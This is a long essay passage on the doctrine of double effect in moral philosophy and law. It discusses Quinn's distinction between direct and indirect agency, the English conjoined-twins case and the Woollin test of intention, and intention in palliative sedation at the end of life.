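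Harrison Lee's *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* (2025) combines two of the objections known as the closeness problem into a dilemma. This may be the strongest version of the problem, and Lee thinks nobody has solved it. The test cases suggest one way to construct a dilemma. If we interpret intentions narrowly, we have to explain why the gunman and Johnston's attackers act wrongly. If we interpret them more broadly, we have to say how broadly, and many broader interpretations make the tactical bomber a deliberate killer.

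Anyone who widens what counts as intended must therefore defend the step from "he intended this, and that was close to it" to "he intended that too". It isn't enough for a criterion to match our verdicts, because we might have chosen it to match them. Pruss challenges critics to show both that the agent did not intend the evil and that the evil is what makes the act wrong. He suggests that throwing a bystander in front of a trolley might be wrong because nobody has the authority to sacrifice him. If so, double effect doesn't have to explain the case.

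Chyrowicz thinks that the debate is deadlocked and that the cases may differ too much for one principle to cover them. She would treat at least some of them individually, as Aquinas treated self-defence. In a later blog post, Pruss also gives up the search for a general rule about closeness, though he keeps double effect. He would keep a narrow account of intention and rewrite each absolute prohibition to separate what the agent must *intend* from what he need only *know*. A murderer must intend something like killing, but need only know that his victim is an innocent person. The gunman intended to kill and knew that his target was a man, so rejecting his excuse requires no claim about closeness.

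Pruss's more careful wording of the ban on murder forbids intentionally imposing an arrangement on the parts of something, knowing that the parts belong to an innocent person and that the arrangement normally rules out life and does so in this case. The potholers break this rule because they intend the man's body to be in small pieces. Bennett's bomber would say that he intended his victims only to lie still, which does not normally rule out life. To show that he breaks the rule, we would have to show that he intended the wounds as well as the stillness.

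## Using people without intending their harm

*Actions, intentions, and consequences*, by the American philosopher Warren Quinn (1989), revised double effect so that it no longer depends on whether people intend the harm they cause. Quinn let them describe what they intend as narrowly as they liked. Bennett's bomber may be right that he intends his victims only to lie still, but he can't deny that he drops bombs on them because he needs them for his plan, and Quinn argued that this is enough to condemn him.

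On his account, a person harms others by *direct agency* if he deliberately involves them in something to further a purpose precisely through their involvement, and that involvement harms them. He harms them by *indirect agency* if he intends no such involvement, or if the involvement he intends does not contribute to the harm. Other things being equal, direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency that does equal harm.

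The terror bomber plainly intends his bombs to hit civilians. Hitting them serves his purpose and harms them, so he acts by direct agency even if he needs them only to seem dead. The tactical bomber needs nothing from the people near the factory and would drop the same bombs if their houses were empty.

### Two groups of untreated patients

Quinn's own pair of cases concerns doctors who face a new and deadly disease without enough resources to study it and treat everyone properly. In one, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the harder-to-cure patients untreated. In the other, they leave the harder-to-cure patients untreated so they can learn how the disease develops. In a summary also titled *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences*, John (2010) notes that both groups of doctors expect to do the same amount of good in the long run. The untreated patients in both cases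 do not know about the decision or consent to it.

The doctors studying the disease could defend themselves as Bennett's bomber does, by saying that they need to watch the disease progress but don't need anyone to die of it, and that they would be delighted if a patient recovered once they had their observations. Quinn doesn't have to dispute this, because the doctors have still made these patients part of a study that works only because the patients go untreated, and going untreated harms them.

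The doctors who ration treatment want nothing from the patients they turn away. If those patients all recovered on their own, the plan would work just as well. These doctors harm by indirect agency, even if they are equally certain that the patients will die. Since both groups merely withhold treatment, the difference between them can't be that one does harm and the other allows it.

Nye (2013), in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, describes a similar pair of cases in which the numbers are the same. In both, doctors let one patient die and save five. In the first case, curing the one patient would take the whole supply of a drug that could instead cure the five. In the second, the doctors withhold the drug so that they can learn how to cure five people with a new strain of a disease by watching an old strain kill the patient.

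A person can also enter someone's plan as an obstacle. The surgeon who crushes a child's skull does so to get the child out of the way, and the potholers act on their companion for the same reason. According to John, Quinn distinguished eliminating people in this way from exploiting them, which may be why many people see craniotomy differently from terror bombing. Quinn did not think that someone who shoots through hostages to reach a criminal directly intends to harm them, since he would fire the same shots if the hostages weren't there.

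### People as material

Quinn defended the distinction by appealing to Immanuel Kant's idea that we must treat people as ends and not merely as means. If someone can serve a goal only by losing something their rights protect, such as their life or freedom, they should normally serve it only voluntarily. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) quote his description of the direct agent, who views his victims "as material to be strategically shaped or framed by his agency". An indirect agent may give his victims' interests too little weight, but he does not presume that the victims are available for his purposes.

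Fischer and colleagues object that consent matters equally on both sides of the distinction, since the patients who miss out on scarce treatment didn't agree to go without it either. This is true, but Quinn's principle is about making people serve a goal, and those patients are not serving one. A harder question is why being made to serve a goal should be worse than being ignored, when the patient dies either way.

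Part of the answer depends on whether the fault lies in the agent's attitude or in how he treats people. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that an appeal to attitude condemns too much. She imagines a surgeon who could save five patients by taking a sixth person's organs. He would do it with little compunction, but he refrains because a senior colleague would disapprove and he wants a promotion. He refrains for this reason only because he sees the sixth person as a mere tool. If acting on an intention that depends on this attitude is always wrong, he acts wrongly in *not* killing for the organs, which is absurd.

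Reibetanz allows that Quinn might instead have meant that the treatment itself is wrong, whatever the attitude behind it. She thinks this would wrongly forbid us to benefit people as a means without their consent. But Quinn's principle applies only when people lose something their rights protect by serving the goal, so he seems to have an answer to her objection.

Nye thinks the doctrine should not depend on the agent's intentions at all. In his version, a benefit counts for less in favour of an act if it comes at someone else's expense. Suppose a man is about to push a bystander in front of a trolley to save five people, and you could call out a warning. If the push is wrong because it saves the five at the bystander's expense, you should warn the bystander, and you should do the same if a robot is about to push him. Nye considers it narcissistic to care more about the purity of your own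 intentions than about what happens to the bystander. Quinn's account keeps intention but changes what the agent has to intend.

### Jack, Sam and the missed school

Fischer and colleagues test Quinn's definition with a case set in a library. Jack wants to ask Mary out but would feel awkward doing it with Sam sitting nearby. He makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse, and Sam leaves to hear it. On the way, a drunk driver hits Sam's car and kills him.

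Jack deliberately involved Sam in something because getting Sam out of the library suited him, and Sam died as a result. Jack therefore meets the definition of direct agency, although his only wrong was telling a small lie.

Quinn could try to exclude Jack by requiring the harm to come from the aspect of Sam's involvement that served Jack's purpose. Jack needed Sam to be out of the library, but the drive killed Sam, not his absence from the library, and Jack could have got him out in many other ways.

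But the same repair excuses Bennett's bomber. He needed the civilians to seem dead, and seeming dead did them no harm. The way he produced that appearance harmed them, and in principle he could have used special effects instead. Jack's case is parallel even if we count dropping the bombs as a further means to the bomber's end, one that killed the civilians, because sending Sam to the coffeehouse was also a further means to Jack's end, and it killed Sam. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn has to specify how close the harm must be to what the agent needs, which is the question he had hoped to avoid.

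A better reply for Quinn is that double effect concerns harms the agent foresees, and Jack had no idea that Sam would die. Fischer and colleagues therefore change the story so that Jack knows drunk drivers are racing in the area and expects one of them to kill Sam. They say that Jack now resembles the tactical bomber, because Sam's death plays no part in his plan. This is less convincing, because Jack is moving Sam out of his way by sending him down a road where he expects Sam to be killed, and the tactical bomber does nothing like that to the people near the factory. Quinn could accept that this Jack harms by direct agency.

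The missed target is a more serious problem for Quinn's definition. A terror bomber aims at a school but hits a hospital. What he intended for the people in the school does not happen, and he intended nothing for the people in the hospital, so by Quinn's definition he harms by indirect agency. But nobody would think the raid easier to justify because he missed. Quinn's definition depends partly on what happens, so missing the target can change how we classify the act.

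Fischer and colleagues also argue that direct agency is not always harder to justify. In one case, we send an unsuspecting Mary to carry a bomb away from some valuable books, knowing that it will probably kill her. In another, we carry it away from the books ourselves and leave it on the table where she is working. We use her to save the books only in the first case, but the two acts seem equally bad. But no collection of books is worth her life, so both acts fail the test of proportionality. If the bomb threatened five people instead, many readers might think it worse to send Mary to carry it than to move it to her side of the room, just as they think it worse to push a man in front of a trolley than to divert the trolley towards him.

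Quinn discussed a further case that he attributed to the philosopher David Lewis. A bomber knows that the enemy's leaders will surrender when they see his bombs explode over a city, an instant before the blast reaches anyone. He doesn't need the blast to affect the inhabitants. Quinn chose the word "involve" partly to cover this bomber, who intends his bombs to explode over people. Fischer and colleagues reply with a bomber whose approach to the city creates an optical illusion that convinces the leaders. An automatic process that he can't stop then releases the bombs. This second bomber seems just as bad, but it is hard to say what he involves the civilians in. A similar doubt arises about Johnston's attackers, who explode their weapon over people but could have used an empty town.

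### McMahan and the flame-thrower

McMahan wanted to keep the core of Quinn's proposal, partly because of a case in which a woman can protect herself from an unjust and possibly lethal attack only by firing a flame-thrower at her attacker from close range. McMahan finds it plausible that she intends only to stop the attacker, not to kill him. But if we say that the terror bomber intends to kill because killing is his way of making people seem dead, we may have to say that the defender intends to kill because killing is her way of stopping the attacker. With Quinn's test, we can condemn the bomber without saying that the defender intends to kill.

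McMahan objects that the test also covers innocent acts. An official who summons someone for jury duty deliberately involves her in a trial and restricts her liberty. Quinn's solution was to apply his principle only to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended. The summons violates no right, so the principle does not apply.

This restriction excludes too much. Suppose you ask your rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up your car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him and you will inherit his money. Despite odds of one in a million, lightning does strike him. Asking him did not violate his rights, so Quinn has no special objection to what you did. McMahan also doubts that people with a new disease have a right to treatment merely because they need it. If they don't, Quinn cannot condemn the doctors in his own example, who study their untreated patients,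 under this restriction.

McMahan's revised definition of direct agency has no such restriction. The agent must intend to affect or involve a person in his plans, and must strictly intend an effect on that person of at least one of these kinds:

1. The effect is itself bad for the person.
2. The agent believes that the effect is bad for the person under another description.
3. The agent believes that, in the circumstances, the effect is enough to cause the person significant harm, or to make such harm highly probable.

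The terror bomber meets the third condition because he intends his bombs to land on people and believes that this will kill or injure them. He meets it even if he misses, since the definition refers to the effects he intends, not the effects he produces. The greedy nephew meets the first condition because McMahan counts exposure to a risk of death as bad in itself. A nephew who only wants his car to stay dry does not meet the first condition, and the risk is too small for him to meet the third.

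The second condition also seems to apply to Pruss's gunman, who intends the death of a mammal and knows that the mammal is a man. It is less clear whether it applies to potholers who accept Quinn's view and claim to intend only to disperse a cloud of molecules, as Pruss (2020) suggests they could. McMahan could reply that they know this effect can also be described as blowing a man up. But they might deny that they intend any effect on a *person*. To answer them, we would have to say that someone who intends an effect on the molecules also intends it on the man they make up. Pruss points out that if we could say that, we could use FitzPatrick's criterion of constitution and would not need Quinn's proposal.

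McMahan's third condition resembles the criterion of certainty, but he applies it only to what the agent intends *for the victim*. The tactical bomber may be certain that his neighbours in the target area will die, but he intends an effect on a factory. The condition therefore distinguishes the two bombers, although much then depends on whether the agent's means includes an effect on a person.

The definition still covers jury duty and the flame-thrower. McMahan argues that these acts can be permissible because of *nullifiers*, facts that cancel the usual objection to direct agency. One is that the agent intends only what the other person has a duty to do, as with the juror. Others are the victim's consent and guilt. On this view, the defender may use the flame-thrower because the attacker is guilty, and her act would still be permissible if she intended to kill him to prevent further attacks.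 Followers of Aquinas cannot accept this, because they think a private person may never intend to kill. McMahan also admits that it is puzzling what the nullifier could be when the attacker is morally innocent.

### Soldiers and surgeons

Supporters of Quinn's revision have to explain much of the old doctrine in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others. He deliberately involves himself in the explosion, and his involvement both protects the others and kills him, so his agency is direct on Quinn's account. Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, points out that if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would say that person intended to harm him. If so, it is hard to see why the soldier doesn't intend the same harm when he jumps.

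Read literally, Quinn's definition also covers risky surgery. A surgeon deliberately operates on a patient because of what the operation will do to her body, and the operation kills her if it goes wrong. Anyone who uses this definition to condemn the terror bomber needs to explain why the surgeon is different.

Consent is the obvious answer, and it fits Quinn's rationale well. The soldier volunteers, and the patient usually agrees to the risk. If she is unconscious, the surgeon can say that he is trying to save her own life and that she would presumably agree, so he is not treating her as material for someone else's purposes.

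But consent does not explain everything the older doctrine tried to explain. People who kill themselves also consent, so a Catholic who thinks suicide wrong cannot use consent to distinguish it from the soldier's sacrifice. Finnis and colleagues answer that the soldier does not choose his own destruction as a means, but that does not make his agency indirect on Quinn's test.

Quinn can condemn the ordinary terror bomber, the potholers and the doctors who study untreated patients without settling whether any of them intends a death. Nelkin and Rickless keep this advantage in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), which defends a secular version of the doctrine that uses Quinn's distinction and gives it a new rationale.

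Quinn's proposal is much less useful to someone who wants an absolute ban on intentionally killing the innocent. He held only that harm by direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it, so a large enough benefit might justify even a terror raid. A defender of the absolute ban still has to decide whether Bennett's bomber kills intentionally, a question Quinn designed his test to avoid.

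## The conjoined twins: a court decides whether a certain death is intended

A court trying someone for murder must address the question that Quinn avoided, because English law defines murder as unlawfully killing someone with the intention either to kill or to cause really serious injury. In September 2000, three judges of the Court of Appeal had to decide whether surgeons would have that intention if they separated a pair of conjoined twins.

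The judges called the twins Jodie and Mary. They were joined at the lower abdomen, and each had her own brain, heart and lungs, but Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive. Jodie's heart pumped blood for both through a shared artery. Doctors expected the strain to kill Jodie within three to six months, or perhaps a little longer, and Mary would die with her. If surgeons at St Mary's Hospital in Manchester separated them, Jodie could expect a fairly normal life. But the surgeons would have to clamp and cut the shared artery, and Mary would die within minutes. The parents, devout Roman Catholics, would not agree to kill one daughter to save the other, so the hospital asked the courts to declare the operation lawful.

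The first judge to hear the case, Mr Justice Johnson, allowed the operation by treating it as an omission. English law sometimes lets doctors stop feeding an unconscious patient who will never recover, because it classes this as an omission. Johnson reasoned that the surgeons would likewise only be withdrawing the blood that Mary received from Jodie. Unlike Bennett's bomber, who redescribes what he intends, Johnson redescribed what the surgeons would do. All three Court of Appeal judges rejected his description in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001) because the surgeons would have to cut into Mary's body. They then had to consider what the surgeons would intend.

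### Virtual certainty

The rule the court had to apply came from the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that the father had not wanted to kill or seriously injure his son. The trial judge told the jury they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury.

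The Lords, then the highest court in the country, held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk. They reduced the conviction to manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, approved a direction to juries from an earlier case, *Nedrick*. Under that direction, if the defendant may not have wanted to cause death or serious injury, the jury may find that he intended it only if it was virtually certain to follow from what he did, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he realised this.

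This is a version of Bentham's oblique intention, limited to results the agent is practically sure of. The Lords had previously tried lower thresholds. In the 1970s, they upheld the murder conviction of a woman named Hyam, who had killed her rival's children by setting fire to the rival's house. Three of the five judges voted to uphold it, but one required her to have foreseen that death or serious injury was highly probable, another that it was probable, and the third that there was a serious risk of it. Steyn admitted that the high threshold also has a drawback, since a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, and would then be guilty only of manslaughter. He thought this acceptable because a judge can still impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

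### The bomb on the aircraft

Lawyers usually explain the rule with the example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to destroy its cargo and collect the insurance. Lord Justice Brooke, one of the appeal judges in the twins' case, took it from a 1993 report by the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales. The man knows that the explosion will kill the crew, though he gains nothing from their deaths and would be glad if they all survived. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle accept that, on the strict view of intention, he doesn't intend to kill them. English law treats him as intending to kill them even though they might conceivably escape by parachute, since he knows how unlikely that is.

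A man who knows that destroying some crates will kill the crew gains nothing by claiming that he intended only to destroy the crates. The court can believe him and still convict him because of what he knew, without deciding how close the deaths are to his plan. By the same reasoning, it can convict Pruss's gunman, who knew that the mammal in front of him was a man.

The exact wording of the rule matters if the bomber thinks his bomb has only an even chance of going off. Under the definition that the Law Commission proposed in 1993, a person also intends any result that he knows would occur "in the ordinary course of events" if he achieved his purpose. The bomber's purpose is to blow up an aircraft in flight, and he knows that this would kill the crew, so he intends their deaths even though his bomb may well fail. The direction approved in *Woollin* does not assume that he achieves his purpose.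 Read literally, it would not cover him, because he didn't think that planting the bomb was virtually certain to kill anyone. Steyn considered the two tests very similar, but the Commission's seems better here, because it would be odd if a man could escape a murder conviction by using an unreliable bomb.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, also makes the bomber a murderer, but without stretching the word "intention". A person acts *purposely* if his conscious object is to cause a result, and *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. Either is enough for murder. This seems a clearer way to set out the law, because it separates two questions that English judges have to answer together. A believer in double effect could agree that the bomber kills knowingly but not purposely, and that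 he deserves the same conviction, since collecting insurance money does not justify killing anyone.

### What the three judges decided

Lord Justice Ward applied *Woollin*. The surgeons knew that cutting the artery would kill Mary, so in law they would have "murderous intent", however unpalatable it was to say so. He set out the conditions of double effect and said that they might be difficult to reconcile with *Woollin*. He could see how the doctrine worked when a doctor gave a dying patient painkillers that also shortened the patient's life, but not how it applied when an operation helped one patient and killed another.

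Brooke agreed that an English court would "inevitably" find that the surgeons intended to kill Mary. He also thought that double effect could not apply, because nobody could say that the surgeons would be acting in Mary's best interests. This version of the doctrine is narrower than the philosophers' version, which has always covered harm to third parties, as in Aquinas's case of self-defence.

Brooke mentioned a 1977 separation in Philadelphia, when Catholic nurses had asked their archdiocese for advice. The advice relied on double effect. The reasoning was that the surgeon would tie one twin's carotid artery to protect the other from poisons that would build up in the first twin's blood after its death, and not to end the first twin's life. Brooke doubted that any English court would accept this. The argument is poor because the poisons would be a danger only once the twin was dead.

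A defender of the strict view could give a better argument that Mary's death was a side effect, like the child's death in Grisez's account of craniotomy. Jodie needed her heart to stop pumping blood for two people, and Mary's death did nothing further to help her. If a machine could have kept Mary alive after the separation, the surgeons would have used it. The Archbishop of Westminster opposed the operation in a written submission, arguing that nobody may save one person by a lethal assault on another.

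Lord Justice Robert Walker came closest to accepting double effect. He said that *Woollin* contained "nothing at all" about someone who acts for a good purpose that he can't achieve without bad consequences. His examples included the commander of an Australian warship who ordered his crew to seal a burning engine room and flood it with inert gas. The order saved the ship but was certain to kill anyone still alive inside. Walker concluded that Mary's death would not be "the purpose or intention of the surgery". Unlike the other two judges, he also held that the operation was in Mary's own interests, because it would give her a separate body even though she would die.

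Walker's account makes it hard to hold the aircraft bomber guilty. The bomber and the surgeon both foresee a certain death that serves no purpose of theirs, so if intention depends on purpose, neither intends it. Walker could answer that he was discussing only people with good purposes. But then the surgeon differs from the bomber in having a better reason, and the doctrine of double effect already covers reasons in its proportionality condition.

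According to the headnote in the law report, the court's view was that the surgeons' foresight did not amount to criminal intent. On the law of murder, this fits only Walker's judgment. Ward and Brooke both held that the surgeons would intend to kill.

### Why the operation was lawful

The three judges nevertheless agreed that the operation could go ahead. Ward and Brooke had found an intention to kill, so they needed a defence. They relied on *necessity*, the principle that an otherwise criminal act can be lawful if it is the only way to avoid a greater evil.

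English courts did not allow necessity as a defence to murder. The leading case was *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which two shipwrecked sailors had killed an ailing cabin boy and eaten him to survive. The court asked who was to judge such a necessity and how anyone could compare the value of lives. Brooke answered that nobody had to choose a victim in the twins' case, because Mary was "self-designated for a very early death". The fact that she was dying can't be enough to distinguish the cases, since the cabin boy was very weak too. The better distinction is that Mary's dependence was killing Jodie, whereas the boy was no threat to the sailors.

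Brooke then applied three requirements from the Victorian judge Sir James Stephen. The act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than is reasonably necessary, and the evil it inflicts must not be disproportionate to the evil it avoids. The third requirement is much the same as the fourth condition of double effect.

Ward gave two reasons of his own. First, the doctors had a legal duty to Mary not to operate and a conflicting duty to Jodie to save her. He asked why letting Jodie die would not count as killing her. Because the duties conflicted, he thought the law had to let the doctors choose the lesser evil. Second, he saw the operation as a kind of self-defence on Jodie's behalf. He imagined a six-year-old boy shooting at everyone in a school playground. The boy is too young to commit a crime, but someone may lawfully kill him to protect the others.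 Walker thought it absurd to call Mary an unjust aggressor, though he gave some weight to protecting Jodie and would have extended the defence of necessity to this case if required.

Ward's first reason supports Moschella's point that people must be able to obey an absolute ban. If the law counts a death as intended whenever someone foresees it as certain, and counts failing to save a patient as killing her, the doctors would have broken an absolute ban on intentional killing whatever they did. Ward and Brooke avoided this conclusion by accepting that intentionally killing an innocent person can sometimes be lawful.

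If the law treats a death foreseen as certain as intended, a judge no longer has to ask whether the death is too close to the plan to be a side effect, but does have to ask when a defence justifies killing someone knowingly. The same applies to a doctor whose painkillers are certain to hasten a death, a problem that English judges have faced since the trial of Dr John Bodkin Adams in 1957. Brooke quoted a medical law textbook by Kennedy and Grubb, which argued that such a doctor intends and causes the death but is innocent because the law permits what he does. Brooke did not decide whether this was right.

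Ward tried to keep the new defence narrow. It applies only where one person cannot be saved without killing another, where the second person's continued life will inevitably kill the first within a short time, and where the second could never live independently. Surgeons separated the twins that November, and Mary died while Jodie survived.

### A narrower meaning for human rights

The judges also had to consider the European Convention on Human Rights, which was about to become part of English law. Article 2 prohibits depriving anyone of life "intentionally", and its few exceptions include nothing like necessity. If the surgeons intended Mary's death in the *Woollin* sense, the operation would apparently breach the Convention.

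Walker held that "intentionally" in Article 2 of the Convention has its ordinary meaning and covers only cases where the purpose is to kill. Ward and Brooke agreed. Brooke therefore held that the surgeons would intend to kill Mary under the law of murder but not under the Convention. These holdings are consistent, since a word can have different meanings in different laws. But Brooke interpreted intention widely only where he could rely on necessity, which suggests that how widely a court interprets it may depend on what other defences are available.

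### Definition or evidence

Lawyers still disagree about whether *Woollin* defines intention or only sets the conditions under which juries may find it. Steyn's speech supports both readings. He said that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which sounds like a definition. But under the direction he approved, jurors are not entitled to find intention unless the death was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. The direction does not require them to find intention when both conditions hold. He also replaced "infer" with "find" in the direction, because academics had complained that "infer" was unclear.

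One commentary, *Woollin: more on foresight and all that*, traces the problem to *Moloney*, a 1985 House of Lords case. Its author had understood *Moloney* to mean that foresight is only evidence of intention, except when the defendant foresees the result as inevitable. Lord Bridge's example was a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester. The man intends to go there, even if it is the last place he wants to be and he is only trying to escape his pursuers.

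The Court of Appeal returned to the question in 2003, in *Matthews and Alleyne*. The defendants had thrown Jonathan Coles, who could not swim, from a bridge into a wide river, and he died. They argued that the trial judge had wrongly treated foreseeing a virtually certain result as the same thing as intending it. According to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the court held that the law had "not yet reached a definition of intent" in those terms. It accepted that the judge had gone too far but upheld the convictions. For that reason, Yule, in *R v Matthews and Alleyne (2003)*, recommends the case to law students as more useful than *Woollin*. If this ruling is correct, Brooke was wrong to say that a court would inevitably find an intention to kill Mary.

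The ruling gives juries some freedom in hard cases. Suppose a father trapped on the roof of a burning building throws his child to the ground, knowing that the fall will almost certainly kill her but that the fire certainly will if she stays. If *Woollin* defines intention, the father intends to kill her and needs a defence. If it only states a rule of evidence, the jury can decide that he did not intend her death.

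But it is hard to say what the jury would then be deciding. Foresight can be evidence of a hidden purpose, as it might be with the men on the bridge. The father and the aircraft bomber have no hidden purpose, and both are certain that somebody will die. To convict the bomber and acquit the father, jurors would need a third idea of intention, neither purpose nor foresight, which no court has defined. They would probably decide by how wicked each man seemed. The evidential reading therefore brings back much of the uncertainty that the rule about virtual certainty was supposed to remove.

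English law has so far been able to tolerate this partly because an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder. If Foot's potholers insisted that they meant only to blow their companion to pieces, a prosecutor could accept this and still prove the intention required for murder. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) proposes dividing murder into two degrees. First-degree murder would require an intention to kill and carry a mandatory life sentence. Killing with an intention to cause serious injury would be second-degree murder, for which a life sentence would be optional. The potholers' claim would then affect which crime they had committed, unless their certainty that he would die counted as an intention to kill him. Rozenberg reports in *Murder, she wrote* that the Commission will publish a separate paper on defences before its final recommendations, which are not due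 until 2028.

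## Pain relief and sedation at the end of life

The judges in the twins' case did not settle how the law should describe a doctor whose painkillers hasten a death. By then, English doctors had worked for over forty years with a direction that Mr Justice Devlin gave the jury in 1957, at the murder trial of Dr John Bodkin Adams. Adams had given increasing doses of opiates to an elderly stroke patient. According to a legal note from University Hospital Southampton, Devlin held that doctors may take all necessary steps to relieve pain and suffering, even if those steps incidentally shorten life. The jury acquitted Adams.

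Pope Pius XII had said much the same to a meeting of anaesthetists that February. *The Principle of Double Effect within Catholic Moral Theology* (Noia, 2017) quotes his answer, which allowed doctors to use narcotics to suppress pain and consciousness even if they foresaw that this would shorten life, provided no other means existed and the patient could still carry out other religious and moral duties.

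Devlin's word "incidentally" can mean that the doctor isn't aiming at the death, or that the drugs hasten it too little to count as its cause. He seems to have relied on both ideas. According to a legal commentary among the papers of the Gosport Independent Panel, which investigated deaths at an English hospital, he told the jury that "no people of common sense" would say a doctor had caused a death because it came at eleven o'clock instead of twelve, or on Monday instead of Tuesday. This is reasonable when treatment shortens life by an hour or a day, but it doesn't help a doctor whose treatment shortens it by a month.

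The same commentary treats a doctor who knows that an injection will significantly shorten life as intending to cause death, much as *Woollin* suggests, but gives him a defence if his purpose was to relieve pain with what he believed was proper treatment. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (House of Lords, 1993; quoted by an Australian politician in ACT Hansard, 1994), Lord Goff said instead that if the treatment is lawful, the law regards the patient's disease as the only cause of death. This can't explain why the treatment is lawful, because his claim about causation already assumes that it is.

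### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Double effect influenced American law more directly through the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). Three doctors, including Timothy Quill, and three gravely ill patients challenged New York's ban on assisting suicide. They argued that because the state let patients on life support hasten their deaths by having it removed, it could not fairly refuse lethal drugs to dying patients who were not on life support.

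The Court upheld the ban. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that a patient who refuses treatment dies of the disease, whereas a patient who takes a lethal prescription dies of the drug. He also relied on intention, writing that the law distinguishes what people do "because of" a result from what they do "in spite of" it. He borrowed another judge's example of General Eisenhower, who sent soldiers to certain death in Normandy to liberate Europe. Similarly, a doctor who gives strong painkillers may intend only to ease pain, but a doctor who assists a suicide must, in the words of a witness Rehnquist quoted, intend that the patient "be made dead".

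Justice Stevens agreed with the result but not with this reasoning. He said that a doctor who prescribes lethal drugs may be trying only to ease the patient's suffering and respect her wishes. He added that many patients who get such a prescription never take the drugs but feel more in control for having them. That is a good reason to think some of these doctors do not intend a death, but it is a much weaker one when the doctor expects the patient to take the drugs and thinks her suffering will end because she dies.

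Rehnquist replied in a footnote that he did not claim the doctors' intentions would differ in every case. "In the absence of omniscience", the state could act on a distinction that was reasonable in general. A confessor or a conscientious doctor applying the doctrine asks what one particular person intends, but New York only had to decide which kinds of conduct to allow. It could permit pain relief and forbid lethal prescriptions without finding out what each doctor intended, though it would then permit some doctors to act with the intention of causing death and forbid others who had no such intention.

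### What the drug and the dose reveal

When a criminal court judges a doctor, the choice of drug can be the best evidence of intention. In 1992, an English jury convicted Dr Nigel Cox of attempted murder. His patient was dying, and painkillers no longer relieved her pain. He injected her with potassium chloride, which can stop the heart but does not relieve pain. A health minister later quoted the judge's summing-up in a written answer in Hansard (1997). The judge said that a doctor who genuinely believes a treatment will benefit the patient, as a therapy or as a painkiller, is "fully entitled" to pursue it even though he recognises a risk to life.

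Cox's injection could relieve the patient only by killing her or by doing something very close to it. If she had survived it unharmed, she would still have been in pain, whereas a doctor who gives morphine has achieved the whole aim if the patient survives and the pain is gone. Cox could perhaps have borrowed Bennett's argument about the bomber and said that he needed his patient's heart to stop and her awareness to end, but did not need her to die. Few jurors would have been persuaded, because they did not need a theory of closeness to see that he had chosen the drug because it could stop a heart.

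Most cases give no such clear sign, because the drugs are ones that doctors use every day. *Palliative sedation* means giving drugs to lower a patient's consciousness when nothing else will relieve the suffering of a life-limiting illness. It precedes an estimated 10 to 18 per cent of deaths among palliative care patients in Europe, according to the *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation* (Surges, Brunsch and colleagues, 2024). The framework's 42 recommendations came out of two rounds of expert review, completed by 66 and then 59 experts. One recommendation states that the aim of sedation is to relieve suffering and not to shorten life.

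The others turn this aim into a procedure that someone else can check. The doctor starts with a sedative whose effect is easy to control, usually midazolam, and doesn't use opioids to sedate. She gives the lowest dose that brings relief, and if it isn't enough, she can follow it with half the starting dose after a set wait. She starts lower for patients who are frail or have poor kidney function. Someone checks the patient at least every twenty minutes until the sedation is adequate, and three times a day after that if it is continuous. The doctor tries light or intermittent sedation before continuous deep sedation unless light sedation clearly won't work in time, as when a patient is bleeding heavily. Surges and colleagues hold that deep sedation for moderate symptoms is not palliative sedation.

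A doctor who follows these steps leaves a record showing a symptom that justified each dose increase. If the chart shows that she raised the dose when the patient was already calm, she will have to explain the increase some other way. Noia imagines a doctor who immediately orders a lethal dose of morphine instead of a low dose with instructions to raise it as necessary. Noia thinks that if this doctor honestly considers why he chose that dose, he may have to admit that he "cannot not intend" the death. Records can also protect a doctor. At Adams's trial, the defence produced notebooks that the nurses had kept during the treatment, which contradicted some of what they remembered in court.

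The records are weaker evidence in the other direction. McIntyre (2004), in *The Double Life of Double Effect*, quotes a doctor, Mark Lema, on a patient who moaned for seventeen hours after sedation began. Lema complained that following the guidelines on raising doses meant the end of life seemed to be "inexorably and senselessly delayed". This sounds like a wish for an earlier death, but the chart would look the same if everyone at the bedside had hoped the patient would live another week. The procedure limits what a doctor does, whatever she wants, and that is probably more useful to the patient than knowing her intention.

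Departing from the guidelines also does not prove much about a doctor's intention. *Listening Until the End*, a 2025 review, reports research in which up to 86 per cent of professionals knew the 2009 European guidance but fewer than 20 per cent followed it consistently. A doctor who skips a step may be hurried or badly trained, and surely most of those who knew the guidance but did not follow it consistently had no wish to kill anybody.

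### Whether the treatment shortens life

All this assumes that the drugs are likely to hasten death. *The Double Effect of Pain Medication* questions whether opioids at the end of life depress patients' breathing and make them die sooner. Noia reports a medical consensus that painkillers in properly adjusted doses are very unlikely to do so.

Studies of sedation have reached similar conclusions. In *Sedative Use in the Last Week of Life* (2003), Nigel Sykes and Andrew Thorns reviewed the records of patients at a London hospice. They found no link between raising the dose of sedatives towards the end and shorter survival, and concluded that doctors rarely need double effect to excuse such prescribing. In *Palliative Sedation in End-of-Life Care and Survival* (2012), Marco Maltoni and colleagues reviewed studies comparing sedated patients with others who had not needed sedation. They also found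 no sign that sedation shortened life.

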